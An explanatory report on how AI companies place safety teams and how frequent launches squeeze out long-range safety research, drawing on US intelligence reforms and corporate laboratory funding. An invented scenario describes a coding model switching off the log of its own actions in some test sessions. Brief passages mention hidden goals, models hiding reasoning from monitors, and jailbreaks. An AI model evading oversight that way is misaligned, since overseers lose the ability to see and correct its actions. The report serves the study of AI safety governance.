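# Where AI companies place their safety evaluation and research teams, and how product launches affect them

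## What safety teams at AI companies do and where they can be placed

A safety team at an AI company looks for ways the company's models could cause serious harm and tries to prevent it. The models are large programs, trained on text, images and code, that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A user might want a model's help with a weapon or a break-in, or the model itself might delete files or pick up passwords that nobody meant it to have. These companies also sell the models, so a safety team works beside colleagues whose job is to release the next one. The team's place in the company affects how much time it has, what it works on, who hears its findings and whether a finding can delay a launch.

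Companies divide safety work differently. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the February 2025 Paris AI summit, lists a preparedness team that measured dangerous abilities, research teams for safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend), and platform safety teams that monitored how customers used the products. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a single Safeguards team that covers most of a model's life, from usage rules to investigations of misuse. Despite the different names, the work falls into roughly four kinds.

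### Four kinds of work

Safety evaluation means testing a model and its safeguards for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. In automatic tests, a program gives the model set questions or simulated tasks and scores the results. Other tests need people. In red teaming, specialists play the attacker. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. These tests take longer, which matters when the model keeps changing. Anthropic ran its automatic biology tests on several versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, but used an earlier version for the red teaming and uplift trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, uses the automatic scores to argue that the earlier version was about as capable.

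Building safeguards is engineering work. Staff help train the model to refuse certain requests, and they build classifiers, which are models that scan traffic and flag or block particular kinds of abuse. Test results often determine which safeguards they build. For example, before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that spammers could use the tool to produce and spread more spam. Before the launch, the team built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

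After a model is released, someone has to monitor how people use it. One method at Anthropic is to summarize individual conversations and then examine the summaries together, because an influence campaign may look harmless one message at a time. Attack testing also continues after release. OpenAI promised continuous automated red teaming for GPT-5.6 and said that its staff reproduce, fix and retest each reported jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses the safeguards).

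Long-range research addresses problems that no current launch depends on, with results expected in months or years. Anthropic lists it separately from its testing and gives the example of risk from models that can do AI research by themselves.

Of the four kinds of work, only testing and building safeguards have launch deadlines. Tests have to finish before the decision they inform, and a safeguard that is a week late leaves the product without that protection for a week. Launch support is any work that a team does because a particular release is coming. Monitoring is continuous, and its timing depends on when attackers act. Research has no outside deadline, so it is the easiest of the four to postpone. The same people often do more than one kind of work, and a researcher with the right skills is an obvious person to ask for help in the week before a launch.

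### From training to public launch

A model passes through several stages before customers see it, and safety staff can step in at each.

| Stage | What the company does | Where safety work enters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers train the model and save copies, called snapshots, along the way | Evaluators test snapshots; safety staff advise on which behaviour to train |
| Before internal deployment | Managers decide whether staff may use the model | A first check for behaviour that could damage the company's own systems |
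| Internal deployment | Staff and automated systems use the model for coding, research and producing training data | Monitoring of that use, and further tests |
| Launch decision | Executives decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what protections | Final evaluations, finished safeguards and a written risk assessment |
| After launch | Customers use the model | Monitoring, action against abusive accounts, repairs to safeguards |

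Internal deployment, the middle stage in this table, is easy to overlook. It means that the company's own staff or systems use a model before its public release, or without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, starts from the expectation that the world's most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues instead define internal deployment by task. They count any model that does privileged work, such as maintaining core infrastructure or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. Their definition fits the risk better, but the usual one makes it easier to put events in order. Some rules already cover this stage. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic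 risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, although Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what information about internal use a company should disclose.

Anthropic added a testing step before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely, because early results suggested a big jump in ability. It had previously let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. For 24 hours, the company kept Mythos Preview out of its agentic tools (software in which a model runs commands by itself) and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic staff. The group wrote a single recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and wider internal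 use began on 24 February.

Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use found no sign of coherent hidden goals. The company reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and says that monitoring rather than the check revealed the most concerning behaviour. Engineers adjusted the training several times in response. In April the company decided against general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic is no longer the only company to check models before internal use. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that can block internal use until the model passes.

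### The five parts of placement

A team's placement is its position in the organisation. The word covers five separate things:

- The reporting line is the chain of managers who set the team's goals, pay and promotions and who receive its findings.
- The budget pays for people and for computing time, which can be a large item. OpenAI put more than 700,000 hours of chip time into an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests in GPT-5.6. On a single chip that would take about 80 years.
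- Tasking is the choice of what the team works on this week.
- Access is what the team can see, and when: early snapshots, versions without safeguards, usage logs, the finished product.
- Decision rights are formal powers to approve, delay or stop a training run or a launch. A right to give advice is a different and weaker thing.

These five parts can vary independently. A team may report to the chief executive, and so look independent on the organisation chart, but take all its tasks from product managers, who send it a queue of features to check before each release. A team deep inside a product group could hold a written right to stop a launch. A committee with a veto may see only a two-page summary. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, relays a related warning that staff in risk departments may not realise they see only what the people they check choose to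 show them. It is therefore reasonable to ask whom a company's safety team reports to, but the answer covers only one of the five parts.

### Where a company can put the team

Safety staff are closest to the launch when they work inside a product group. They hear about new features early and know the engineers who can fix a fault. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) sets out the case for a similar arrangement, in which existing teams divide risk work by subject (OpenAI denies that it disbanded the central team). The argument is that a central function can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The drawback of working inside a product group is that the manager who receives a safety finding usually also answers for the launch date.

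A team inside the research division sees models earlier still, while they are in training. In July 2026, OpenAI moved safety under a joint head of research and safety. Its research chief, Mark Chen, explained that he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in model, product and launch decisions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Safety research can also be placed close to daily operations. Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team to study topics such as resistance to jailbreaks and to work closely with the people who run its protections.

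A separate safety team that reports to the chief executive has its own head, who ranks alongside the heads of product and research and does not need their permission to raise a problem. The team still depends on the attention of the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue. Reporting to the board bypasses the chief executive. This suits people who check others' work better than people who build things, since directors can act on a finding about whether controls work but cannot repair a classifier. Directors mostly work part-time and depend on executives for information, so Schuett argues that they need an independent ally inside the company.

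Government institutes and independent testers, such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, work outside the company. No product manager sets their pay, but they see only what the company agrees to show them, often for a short period, and may lack the context to interpret it. A company can combine these options. Anthropic, for example, used its own teams, an executive responsible for its safety policy, and outside testers on the same model.

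### The three lines model

Banks and many other large firms combine several of these positions using a standard scheme called the three lines model. It dates from around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed it.

In an AI company, the first line is the managers in charge of research and products, who have to keep their own models safe. The second line, usually the risk and compliance departments, advises, monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) add that auditors should have unrestricted access to internal information, and that a company can employ them itself, hire them from outside or do both.

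A typical AI safety team fits this scheme badly. Schuett places lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if they only give support. By that criterion, people who build a classifier are in the first line. When they also assess whether it is good enough for a launch, they are doing second-line work on their own product. A bank can avoid this by hiring a second set of people, but a small AI company may have only a handful of staff who understand the assessment, and it needs them to build the classifier.

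The other difficulty is how often models are released. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model release comes about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would span three releases. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, but a slow audit can still be useful for examining who may override a release decision, because those findings last longer.

It is also unclear how well the model works in industries that already use it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Common complaints are that the second line is too close to the staff who bring in revenue or lacks the skill to challenge them, and that everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Schuett still thinks the model is worth adopting, mainly because auditors would find practices that look good on paper but fail in use.

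AI companies had adopted little of the three lines model by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. None of the policies described a central function that coordinates all AI risk work, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in any detail, and it did not make clear whether that officer belonged to the first or second line. Companies may do more than their published policies describe.

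### An invented example

In this invented example, a company plans to launch a coding assistant on a fixed date. Nine days before the launch, someone on its twelve-person safety team notices that the model switched off the log of its own actions in 3 of 40 long test sessions. Engineers could build a filter for this in four days, and the safety team would need three more days to retest it. Retraining the model would take three weeks.

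Suppose the safety team belongs to the product group, and its head reports to the vice-president who runs the launch. She tells the engineers about the problem that afternoon, and they start on a fix the next morning. They finish four days before the launch date, and a retest completed a day before the launch shows that the rate has fallen to 1 in 40. The vice-president, whose bonus depends on the date, decides whether that is low enough. He launches on time. The chief executive reads one line saying that the team found a problem and a fix is in place.

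If the same twelve people work under the head of research instead, colleagues who trained the model take an interest and spend three days tracing the fault to a set of training tasks, which they correct for the next model. The head of research has no say over this launch and can only send advice, which reaches the product group with six days left. The engineers start the next morning and finish the filter with one day left. That is too late for a retest, so the assistant launches on time with an untested filter, though its successor will probably not have the fault.

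In the third version, the team is a separate function under the chief executive, with its own budget and a written right to hold a launch. It has tested the model but has no access to the finished product. The launch manager reasonably asks whether customers would ever see the fault, and the team takes four days to get access and repeat the sessions. With five days left, the head of safety holds the launch. The filter and the retest delay it by three days, and the chief executive, who now knows the figure, decides whether 1 in 40 is acceptable.

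Much of the difference comes from the teams' access and decision rights. If the product-group team also had a written right to hold the launch, it could get the quick repair and insist on a better one, though its head would be overruling the man who sets her pay. Without that right, the separate team would spend four days confirming the fault and could then only report it in a memo.

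## How launch support takes time from long-range research

When the fault turned up nine days before the launch, some of the twelve people in that example may have been halfway through a study that no product depended on. They would have put it aside, and rightly, since the study could wait two weeks and the launch could not. But the same is true at every launch, so a team can make a sensible choice each time and still finish the year with almost no research done.

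### Why research gives way

A launch request comes with a deadline. If the tests for a new coding assistant are not finished in time, the company either delays the launch or releases the assistant without the results. A specific person, usually a product manager, also keeps asking for the results until they are ready. People notice when the work is done because the product ships, and the tester can cite it at the next pay review.

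A study of whether a model can learn to hide its reasoning from the software that monitors it may take eight months and may fail. Nobody outside the team is waiting for it, and a week's delay has no visible effect. A manager planning the coming week therefore weighs a definite launch problem against a delay that seems to do almost no harm, and chooses the launch work. The manager makes the same choice the next month, and the study keeps slipping a week at a time, though nobody ever decides to cancel it.

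James March and Herbert Simon made an early version of this argument in their 1958 book *Organizations*, which claimed that routine work drives out planning. The idea is known as Gresham's law of planning, after the economic rule that bad money drives out good. A common explanation, which Abramowitz repeats in a blog post, is that people do routine tasks first to clear their desks for serious decisions, but never finish clearing them. Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning* reproduces a later passage in which Simon names crises, as well as everyday activities, as a cause.

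Launch work may take time from research because it is routine as well as because it is urgent. A set of tests that a team has already run on six models has known steps and a clear end, so someone with a free afternoon may pick it over an open research problem even when neither is due. An experiment could check this by giving people both kinds of task and no deadline. In real organisations, the effects of routine and urgency are harder to separate because routine work usually has a deadline too.

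Acquisition Talk's *Gresham's Law of Programming* (2022) describes an early case that also involved a change of placement, drawing on Mark Mandeles's history of the B-52 bomber. Between 1919 and 1926, the technical staff at McCook Field, a US military aviation centre, worked mostly on fundamental research, while officials in Washington handled procurement. In 1927 a reorganisation moved procurement into a new division to coordinate it better with development. Testing and paperwork for purchases then took up more and more of the engineers' time, which unintentionally displaced long-term work on engines. Some of the extra paperwork came from the reorganisation itself, so the case doesn't show how much research time the purchasing work alone would have taken.

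### What happened to intelligence analysts

The record is fuller for intelligence agencies, because several inquiries have examined how their analysts spend their time. The same analysts often have to produce both in-depth research and current intelligence, which is short, fast reporting for officials on the day's events. In the United States, the most prestigious outlet for current intelligence is the President's Daily Brief.

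The WMD Commission examined US intelligence agencies after they misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. *Analysis*, a chapter of its 2005 report, describes managers and analysts across the agencies frustrated that they could not find time for long-term research. Managers often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they wrote rather than their depth, and one analyst said that an office with nothing in the Daily Brief had a bare cupboard.

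An analyst working on Iraq told the Commission that demand for current reporting had become so heavy that he gave up long-term research, and then stopped reading his daily intelligence reports. He handed the reading to a junior colleague, who had no expertise in Iraqi weapons and picked out whatever looked interesting. Giving up the reading seems worse than giving up the research, because his current reports depended on what he read. The Commission called the example unusually dramatic and put its statistics on the problem in a classified version of its report, so outsiders cannot tell how common such cases were.

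The Daily Brief, which was meant to tell the president what was most important, also left out specialists' technical assessments of weapons. These were too cumbersome for a short daily item, and briefers without technical training found them hard to discuss. A safety team's research could likewise be left out of a launch review if it fits under none of the review's headings.

Heidenrich (2007), in *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, gives one of the few numbers. He quotes an analyst who estimated from memory that the share of his or her time available for long-term products had fallen from 60 percent to between 20 and 25 percent over about 15 years. The estimate comes from a survey of hundreds of analysts by a fellow at a CIA research centre, but Heidenrich reports no average. He also notes that some supervisors thought the agencies were doing more long-term work than people gave them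 credit for.

Teams that go too long without time for long-range work can lose the skill to do it. By 2006, the CIA had only one analyst with more than ten years' experience for every ten with less than four. Carl Ford, a former head of intelligence at the State Department, warned that the agencies had neglected strategic work for so long that most analysts no longer knew how to do it. At that point, analysts would need training as well as time.

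These complaints predate 2005. Davis's 2002 paper *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* reviewed six critiques of US intelligence from 1996 to 1998. Most recommended more in-depth work, even if it meant less current reporting. The Rumsfeld Commission, which studied the threat from ballistic missiles, complained that each new crisis put long-term threats "on the back burner". It wanted a group of analysts dedicated to those threats, and extra resources if the agencies could not reduce the short-term demands.

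Davis, who worked at the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, observed that leaders always seemed to tell analysts more clearly what to do more of than what to do less of, which makes such advice hard to follow. If a manager asks for more research and leaves every existing duty in place, the analyst has to find the time and will probably put the duties with deadlines first. The CIA did expand its in-depth projects and training after these critiques, but following the attacks of 11 September 2001 it moved many people into counter-terrorism and put some of the related plans on hold.

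### The arithmetic

A simple formula shows how quickly launches can use up a team's year. Suppose that n people each work w weeks a year, and that the company makes k launches, each of which costs the team c person-weeks. A person-week is one person's work for one week. The share of time left for research is then

1 − kc/(nw)

A team of ten people who each work 46 weeks a year has 460 person-weeks. If supporting a launch takes 40 person-weeks, four launches a year leave 65 percent of the team's time for research, and ten leave 13 percent.

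This overstates the time left for research, because people also need time to get back into their work after an interruption. They have to reread notes, restart experiments and remember why they chose a method. If each of the ten people loses half a week this way after every launch, a launch takes 45 person-weeks from research instead of 40. The table also shows how long the team has between launches, assuming the launches are evenly spaced and all ten people work on each one for four weeks. All the inputs are invented.

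| Launches a year | Left for research | Left after half a week each to restart | Weeks between launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 80% | 19 |
| 4 | 65% | 61% | 7.5 |
| 6 | 48% | 41% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 30% | 22% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 13% | 2% | 0.6 |

The last column may matter more than the percentages. An experiment that needs six uninterrupted weeks fits between launches at four a year but not at six, even though nearly half the team's time is still nominally free at six. The company could avoid these interruptions by permanently assigning some people to launches, but at ten launches a year that would take almost nine of the team's ten people.

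Each additional launch also takes a larger share of the remaining research time. The fifth launch takes 40 of the remaining 300 person-weeks, while the eleventh takes 40 of the remaining 60.

Hiring helps, but at ten launches a year the company would need 25 people to keep 65 percent of the team's time free. More staff may also attract more requests. According to Davis, officials knew that the CIA had more analysts to spare on many subjects than other agencies did, and they regularly asked for more than it could handle.

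The formula also applies to the analyst whom Heidenrich quotes. The WMD Commission reports that the number of analysts fell by more than a third from the late 1980s through most of the 1990s. If the amount of current work had stayed the same, a cut of one third would have raised its share of that analyst's time from 40 percent to 60 percent, leaving 40 percent for research. The analyst reported 20 to 25 percent for research. If that memory is accurate, demand for current work probably grew while staff numbers fell.

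### How often AI companies launch

Launches have become much more frequent. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the main text and reasoning models released by seven AI companies since March 2023. There were 8 releases that year, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. That is just over three per company in 2025, and between six and seven a year at the 2026 rate. This increase would reduce the share of time the ten-person team above spends on research from about 70 percent to about 43 percent, not counting the time needed to restart research after each launch.

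Counting only the main models leaves out a lot of the launch work. In November 2026, the eight latest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included documents for an image generator, a voice model and a cybersecurity model. Four of the eight were addenda or updates to earlier safety documents. For each one, somebody had to decide which tests to repeat and write up the results.

Anthropic kept up a similar pace. It published system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, then a joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out later in September and Haiku 5.5 in October, each with its own card. At 40 person-weeks each, those six cards would have taken 240 person-weeks, but ten people can work fewer than 180 in four months. Anthropic must therefore have had more than ten people on this work, or averaged fewer than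 40 person-weeks per launch, or both.

Some launches clearly take less work. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that because Haiku 5.5 was well behind its most advanced models, the company used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons risk and skipped the trials with human experts and participants. For several other risks, it reasoned that Haiku 5.5 would stay below the threshold because a stronger model had. If four of ten launches take 40 person-weeks each and the other six take 10 each, the hypothetical team keeps 52 percent of its time for research instead of 13 percent. The workload therefore depends less on the number of launches than on how many involve a model with new abilities and how much of the testing a company can automate.

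### OpenAI's "code red"

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo about the need to improve ChatGPT. Google had released a model that outperformed OpenAI's on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's models were improving at programming. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a report from the Financial Times, draws on accounts from ten current and former employees, who said the company was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. According to one person, some of this began before the memo, as OpenAI had been closing unrelated projects over the past year.

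The shortage they described was mainly of computing time. Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing credits. Several people said that in recent months, researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test whether an idea worked. A research team can lose computing time this way even if it spends no hours on a launch. The capacity formula also applies to computing time, with chip-hours in place of person-weeks.

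Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment and included hundreds of projects beyond any single product. Both sides could be right, because research on future language models may be long-term and make up most of the research Chen counted, while a researcher with a different approach gets very little. Settling the matter would require a breakdown of the spending.

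Leaders can also refuse research requests for reasons other than urgency. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data. He left in January 2026 after leaders rejected his requests for staff and computing power. According to people familiar with the dispute, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing kind of model was more promising. Pachocki might have reached that judgment about the merits of the research even without competition from other companies.

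Most of these complaints concern research in general, and the teams that felt neglected included those working on video and images. The report says little about safety research, though it does mention Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave and left for Anthropic. Two people said she had been given an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. So the "code red" is fairly good evidence that competition can redirect a company's research, but we can't infer much from it about how much time its safety researchers lost.

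### What companies publish about safety

Published papers are another, rougher guide to what safety researchers work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly concern a model before its release. The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of a larger set of generative AI papers for risks that arise in use, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of company papers addressed these risks. Six covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot.

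Launch deadlines seem unlikely to be the main reason for this pattern, even though a team that spends its year testing models will tend to write papers about testing. Universities have no products to launch, and only 6 percent of their papers covered the same risks. Alignment, much of which is long-range research, was also one of the companies' main subjects, so launches had not displaced it by early 2025. Strauss and colleagues point to commercial incentives, including a reluctance to publicise harm from a company's own products, and to the influence of researchers who worry most about human extinction.

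Paper counts also don't measure how staff spend their time. Google DeepMind's paper output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because staff were busy with Gemini, its main product, or because the company withheld results to keep them from competitors. Only the first explanation would mean that researchers had less time.

### Does launch work improve research?

In his reply to the Financial Times, Chen argued for mixing the two kinds of work. He said that putting models into use speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous. Researchers who never help with a launch may spend a year on a weakness that engineers have already fixed, or on a test that nobody can run on a real product. The WMD Commission had a similar worry, which is partly why it wanted at least half of the analysts in its proposed research unit to serve there only temporarily.

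Two of the critiques that Davis reviewed also favoured work close to the customer. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that government analysts have the advantage of secret information and knowledge of what officials need now, but no general advantage over academics at long-term analysis of familiar subjects. Safety researchers inside an AI company are in a similar position, since they can study unreleased models and usage records that outsiders cannot see. This supports doing research that uses such access, but much of that research is not tied to a product launch.

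Davis thought analysts could build expertise even during heavy quick-turnaround work if they used the daily reports to figure out, for example, how a country's politics really worked. But he thought formal research projects and training were better for this.

A wartime example in Heidenrich shows how well short-term support and longer-range research can work together. In 1942, analysts at the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime US intelligence agency, prepared detailed studies of North Africa's ports and railways to support the scheduled American invasion. In 1943 the same branch began to apply economic analysis to its studies of infrastructure. Its economists in London helped direct Allied bombers to German fighter factories and then to oil production, and the resulting fuel shortage nearly grounded the German air force. This later success depended on people who had time to do more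 with the kind of material that had been urgently needed for the invasion.

The same condition applies to launch work at AI companies. Safety researchers can learn from a launch which tests fail in practice and how customers use a model in unexpected ways, but they then need free weeks to study what they learned. The team in the table would have 19 free weeks before the next launch if the company launched twice a year, and three free days if it launched ten times.

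## How separate research units are protected and why they are closed

A team that gets three free days between launches can't do much research. The usual remedy is to move some of its people into a separate unit with no launch work. The unit has its own head and budget, and colleagues with urgent requests have to go elsewhere. This frees up research time immediately, but the unit tends to run into trouble years later. Few people notice the loss in the week after a long-range unit closes, so it lasts only as long as someone senior wants to fund its work or read it.

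### The WMD Commission's design

The WMD Commission found that daily reporting displaced research across the US intelligence agencies, and it proposed a separate research unit. Under the plan in *Analysis*, the unit would be part of the National Intelligence Council, a small body of senior analysts that prepares long-range assessments for all the agencies. Some of the staff would be permanent, and at least half would be on loan from the agencies, usually for two years, or less if they had a single pressing project to finish.

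The Commission expected the loans to help both the research unit and the offices that lent the analysts. Analysts fresh from daily reporting would know what worried officials, so they would be less likely to pursue interesting questions that were of little use to decision-makers. During the loan, they could use a shared computer network to consult colleagues who were still doing current work. Afterward, they would bring deeper knowledge of their subjects back to their old offices.

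Two-year loans also have drawbacks. Two years is enough for two or three eight-month studies, but too short for a research programme in which the fourth year's work depends on what failed in the first three. An analyst on loan also still has a career in the home office, which may do little harm when the subject is a foreign army. But an AI safety researcher on loan from a product group would have a personal reason not to spend the two years showing that the group's safeguards don't work.

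The Commission also wanted the agencies to fund at least one non-profit research institute and largely leave it to manage itself. Its staff would work on strategic questions and challenge accepted views. The Commission advised against making a single office within the agencies responsible for all dissent. It thought such an office might lose credibility over time, become an unattractive place to work and develop its own biases. A research unit at an AI company would probably have the same problems if colleagues knew it only for arguing against releases.

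### What the agencies built

The council did create a Long-Range Analysis Unit, which later became the Strategic Futures Group, according to *Seeking for Strategy* (Treverton, 2018), a short history by a former council chair. The group did most of the work on *Global Trends*, a public report that looks 15 to 20 years ahead. For the 2017 edition, council staff travelled to more than 30 countries and consulted about 2,000 people. The group also covered subjects that didn't fit any one officer's portfolio, such as climate change, food, water and health. Agencies outside intelligence came to value this work, partly because it was unclassified and they could share it with foreign governments. Treverton gives the example of USAID, the foreign aid agency.

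The council was less protected from daily demands than the Commission had hoped. The Commission had chosen it partly because it was one of the few places in the intelligence agencies that concentrated on long-term work. But the reform that created a director of national intelligence in the same period also gave the council the new job of supporting the White House committees that handle daily policy. In 2016 it produced about 700 papers, nearly three per working day. More than half were memos to the national security adviser or other senior White House staff. Some addressed fairly deep questions, such as how Vladimir Putin would respond to a particular American step, but Treverton writes that all of them took time from strategic analysis.

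Treverton is describing the whole council, which had about 150 staff, so the Strategic Futures Group may have kept more of its time for long-range work than the rest of the council did. But a division with little urgent work can be given more later. If an AI company puts its long-range researchers under a head of research and later makes that person responsible for launch reviews, the researchers will be the easiest people to ask for help.

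### Three units and their patrons

The Strategic Futures Group was one of three well-known American units for long-range analysis that officials eventually closed.

| | Board of National Estimates | Office of Net Assessment | Strategic Futures Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to | Director of Central Intelligence | Secretary and deputy secretary of defence | Director of national intelligence, through the council |
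| Size | A senior board with a separate drafting staff | About a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million | Part of a council of about 150 people |
| Main output | Joint estimates by the intelligence agencies | Mostly classified studies looking 20 to 30 years ahead | *Global Trends*, about every four years, and papers on subjects such as climate and health |
| End | Abolished in 1973 | Disestablished in March 2025, later restored in a reduced form | Closed in 2025 |

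The Board was created in 1950. William Colby abolished it soon after he became director, and later wrote that he had sensed an "ivory-tower mentality" there. Many members had spent most of their careers at the CIA and held fixed views that clashed with the Pentagon's. In USC Dornsife's *An invisible government agency produces crucial national security intelligence*, two former chairs of the council recall that Colby's predecessor, James Schlesinger, and the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also thought the Board too detached and academic.

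Colby also mentioned in the same passage that President Nixon and Kissinger had kept the Board out of some of their most sensitive foreign dealings. Kissinger was therefore partly responsible for the detachment he complained about. Shutting analysts out of important discussions can make their papers less useful, which then gives officials a better reason to ignore them.

The quality of the Board's work seems to have mattered less. Two former chairs of the council that succeeded it, writing for the consulting firm SMA, judge that the Board's office and later the council got most of the big issues right, and that both assessed the Soviet strategic threat more accurately than policymakers did. As former chairs, they are hardly neutral. But even accurate estimates don't always influence policy. In 1990 the council correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up, and Treverton says the estimate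 had virtually no effect on American policy.

Colby replaced the Board with officers who each covered a region or subject and reported directly to him. Later chairs of the council worried constantly about staying relevant and came to think that an officer who attended policy meetings was worth more than a written estimate. Working closely with policymakers helped the council keep its customers, but it also made the council a natural place to send the requests that led to those 700 papers.

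The Office of Net Assessment, founded in the year the Board closed, lasted 51 years, the first 41 under Andrew Marshall. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article by former staff member Andrew Krepinevich, explains that the office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's most senior leaders so that nobody in between could block or weaken them. This gave it unusual access but very few readers who might defend it. Some of its studies went to only one or two people, according to The New York Times (2025), and its riskier research sometimes produced nothing the military could use soon.

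In February 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley asked the Pentagon for a record of the Office of Net Assessment's assessments since 2007 and its contracts over the past decade. He suspected that the office was wasting money and not doing its job. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reported that five weeks later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered managers to reassign the staff and cancel the contracts. The Pentagon said it wanted to focus resources on the most pressing challenges. Hegseth also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities.

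Krepinevich's main answer is that the office concluded in the 1990s that China meant to overturn the American-led order, when few people in Washington saw China as a future threat. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, adds that closing the office would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities. The forecast about China is impressive, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate from one forecast while so many of the office's studies remain secret. The office's defenders could therefore do little to prove Grassley wrong in public. Long-range safety researchers might face a similar difficulty if their company keeps most of their work confidential.

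The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), a list from the Pentagon's historical office, still listed both the office and its director's post as disestablished in June 2026 and recorded no successor. Both may be right if the new office has no director who advises the secretary. It would then lack the reporting line that had made the original office unusual.

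Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group in August 2025. A *Fact Sheet* from her office (ODNI) accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It objects that a draft of the next *Global Trends* broke professional standards and ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. Other analysts could check the draft against professional standards, but the objection about priorities would apply to any forecast that reflected badly on current policy, however careful it was.

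Former officials gave a different explanation. They said the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Gabbard stopped the drafted edition and closed the group that wrote it, so outsiders have little evidence for judging either account. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* notes that earlier editions had raised the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration, but that doesn't show whether this draft was good.

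By then the group had lost the people best placed to protect it. In May, Gabbard had fired the council's two acting heads. They had approved a report that cast doubt on links the White House had drawn between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Common Dreams noted that one of them had previously run the Strategic Futures Group. Gabbard was also cutting her whole office from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,300, so the group might have been vulnerable even without a dispute over its findings.

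Sometimes a unit's only protector is its own head. The Pentagon's Force Transformation Office had a single leader, Arthur Cebrowski, who died in November 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the office as rudderless after his death, and the Pentagon largely dismantled it and moved the staff into its policy division. The Office of Net Assessment lasted ten years after its director, Andrew Marshall, retired. An AI company that builds a research unit around one famous scientist will probably have to decide the unit's future again when that person leaves.

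### Who pays for corporate research

Companies have faced the same choice in funding their laboratories. Under central funding, headquarters pays for research out of the company's general budget and the laboratory chooses most of its projects. Under divisional funding, each division pays for the projects it wants. A division that makes printers will pay for a better printer, but it has little reason to pay for a discovery that mainly helps another division or arrives after its current managers have left. Under central funding, however, researchers can spend years on work that no division can use.

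In *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge* (2004), Nicholas Argyres and Brian Silverman tested whether the way companies organise research affects what it produces. They compared the patents of 71 large, research-intensive American companies according to how centralised their research was. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so later citations roughly measure a patent's influence. Patents from companies with more centralised research had more influence on later technology, across a broader range of fields. The evidence was mixed on whether centralised laboratories also drew on a wider range of earlier technologies.

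The study compares companies that chose their own structures. A company whose businesses share a lot of technology may centralise its research for that reason, and its patents might have been influential even without centralisation. Influence also doesn't guarantee profit, since many of the later citations may come from competitors.

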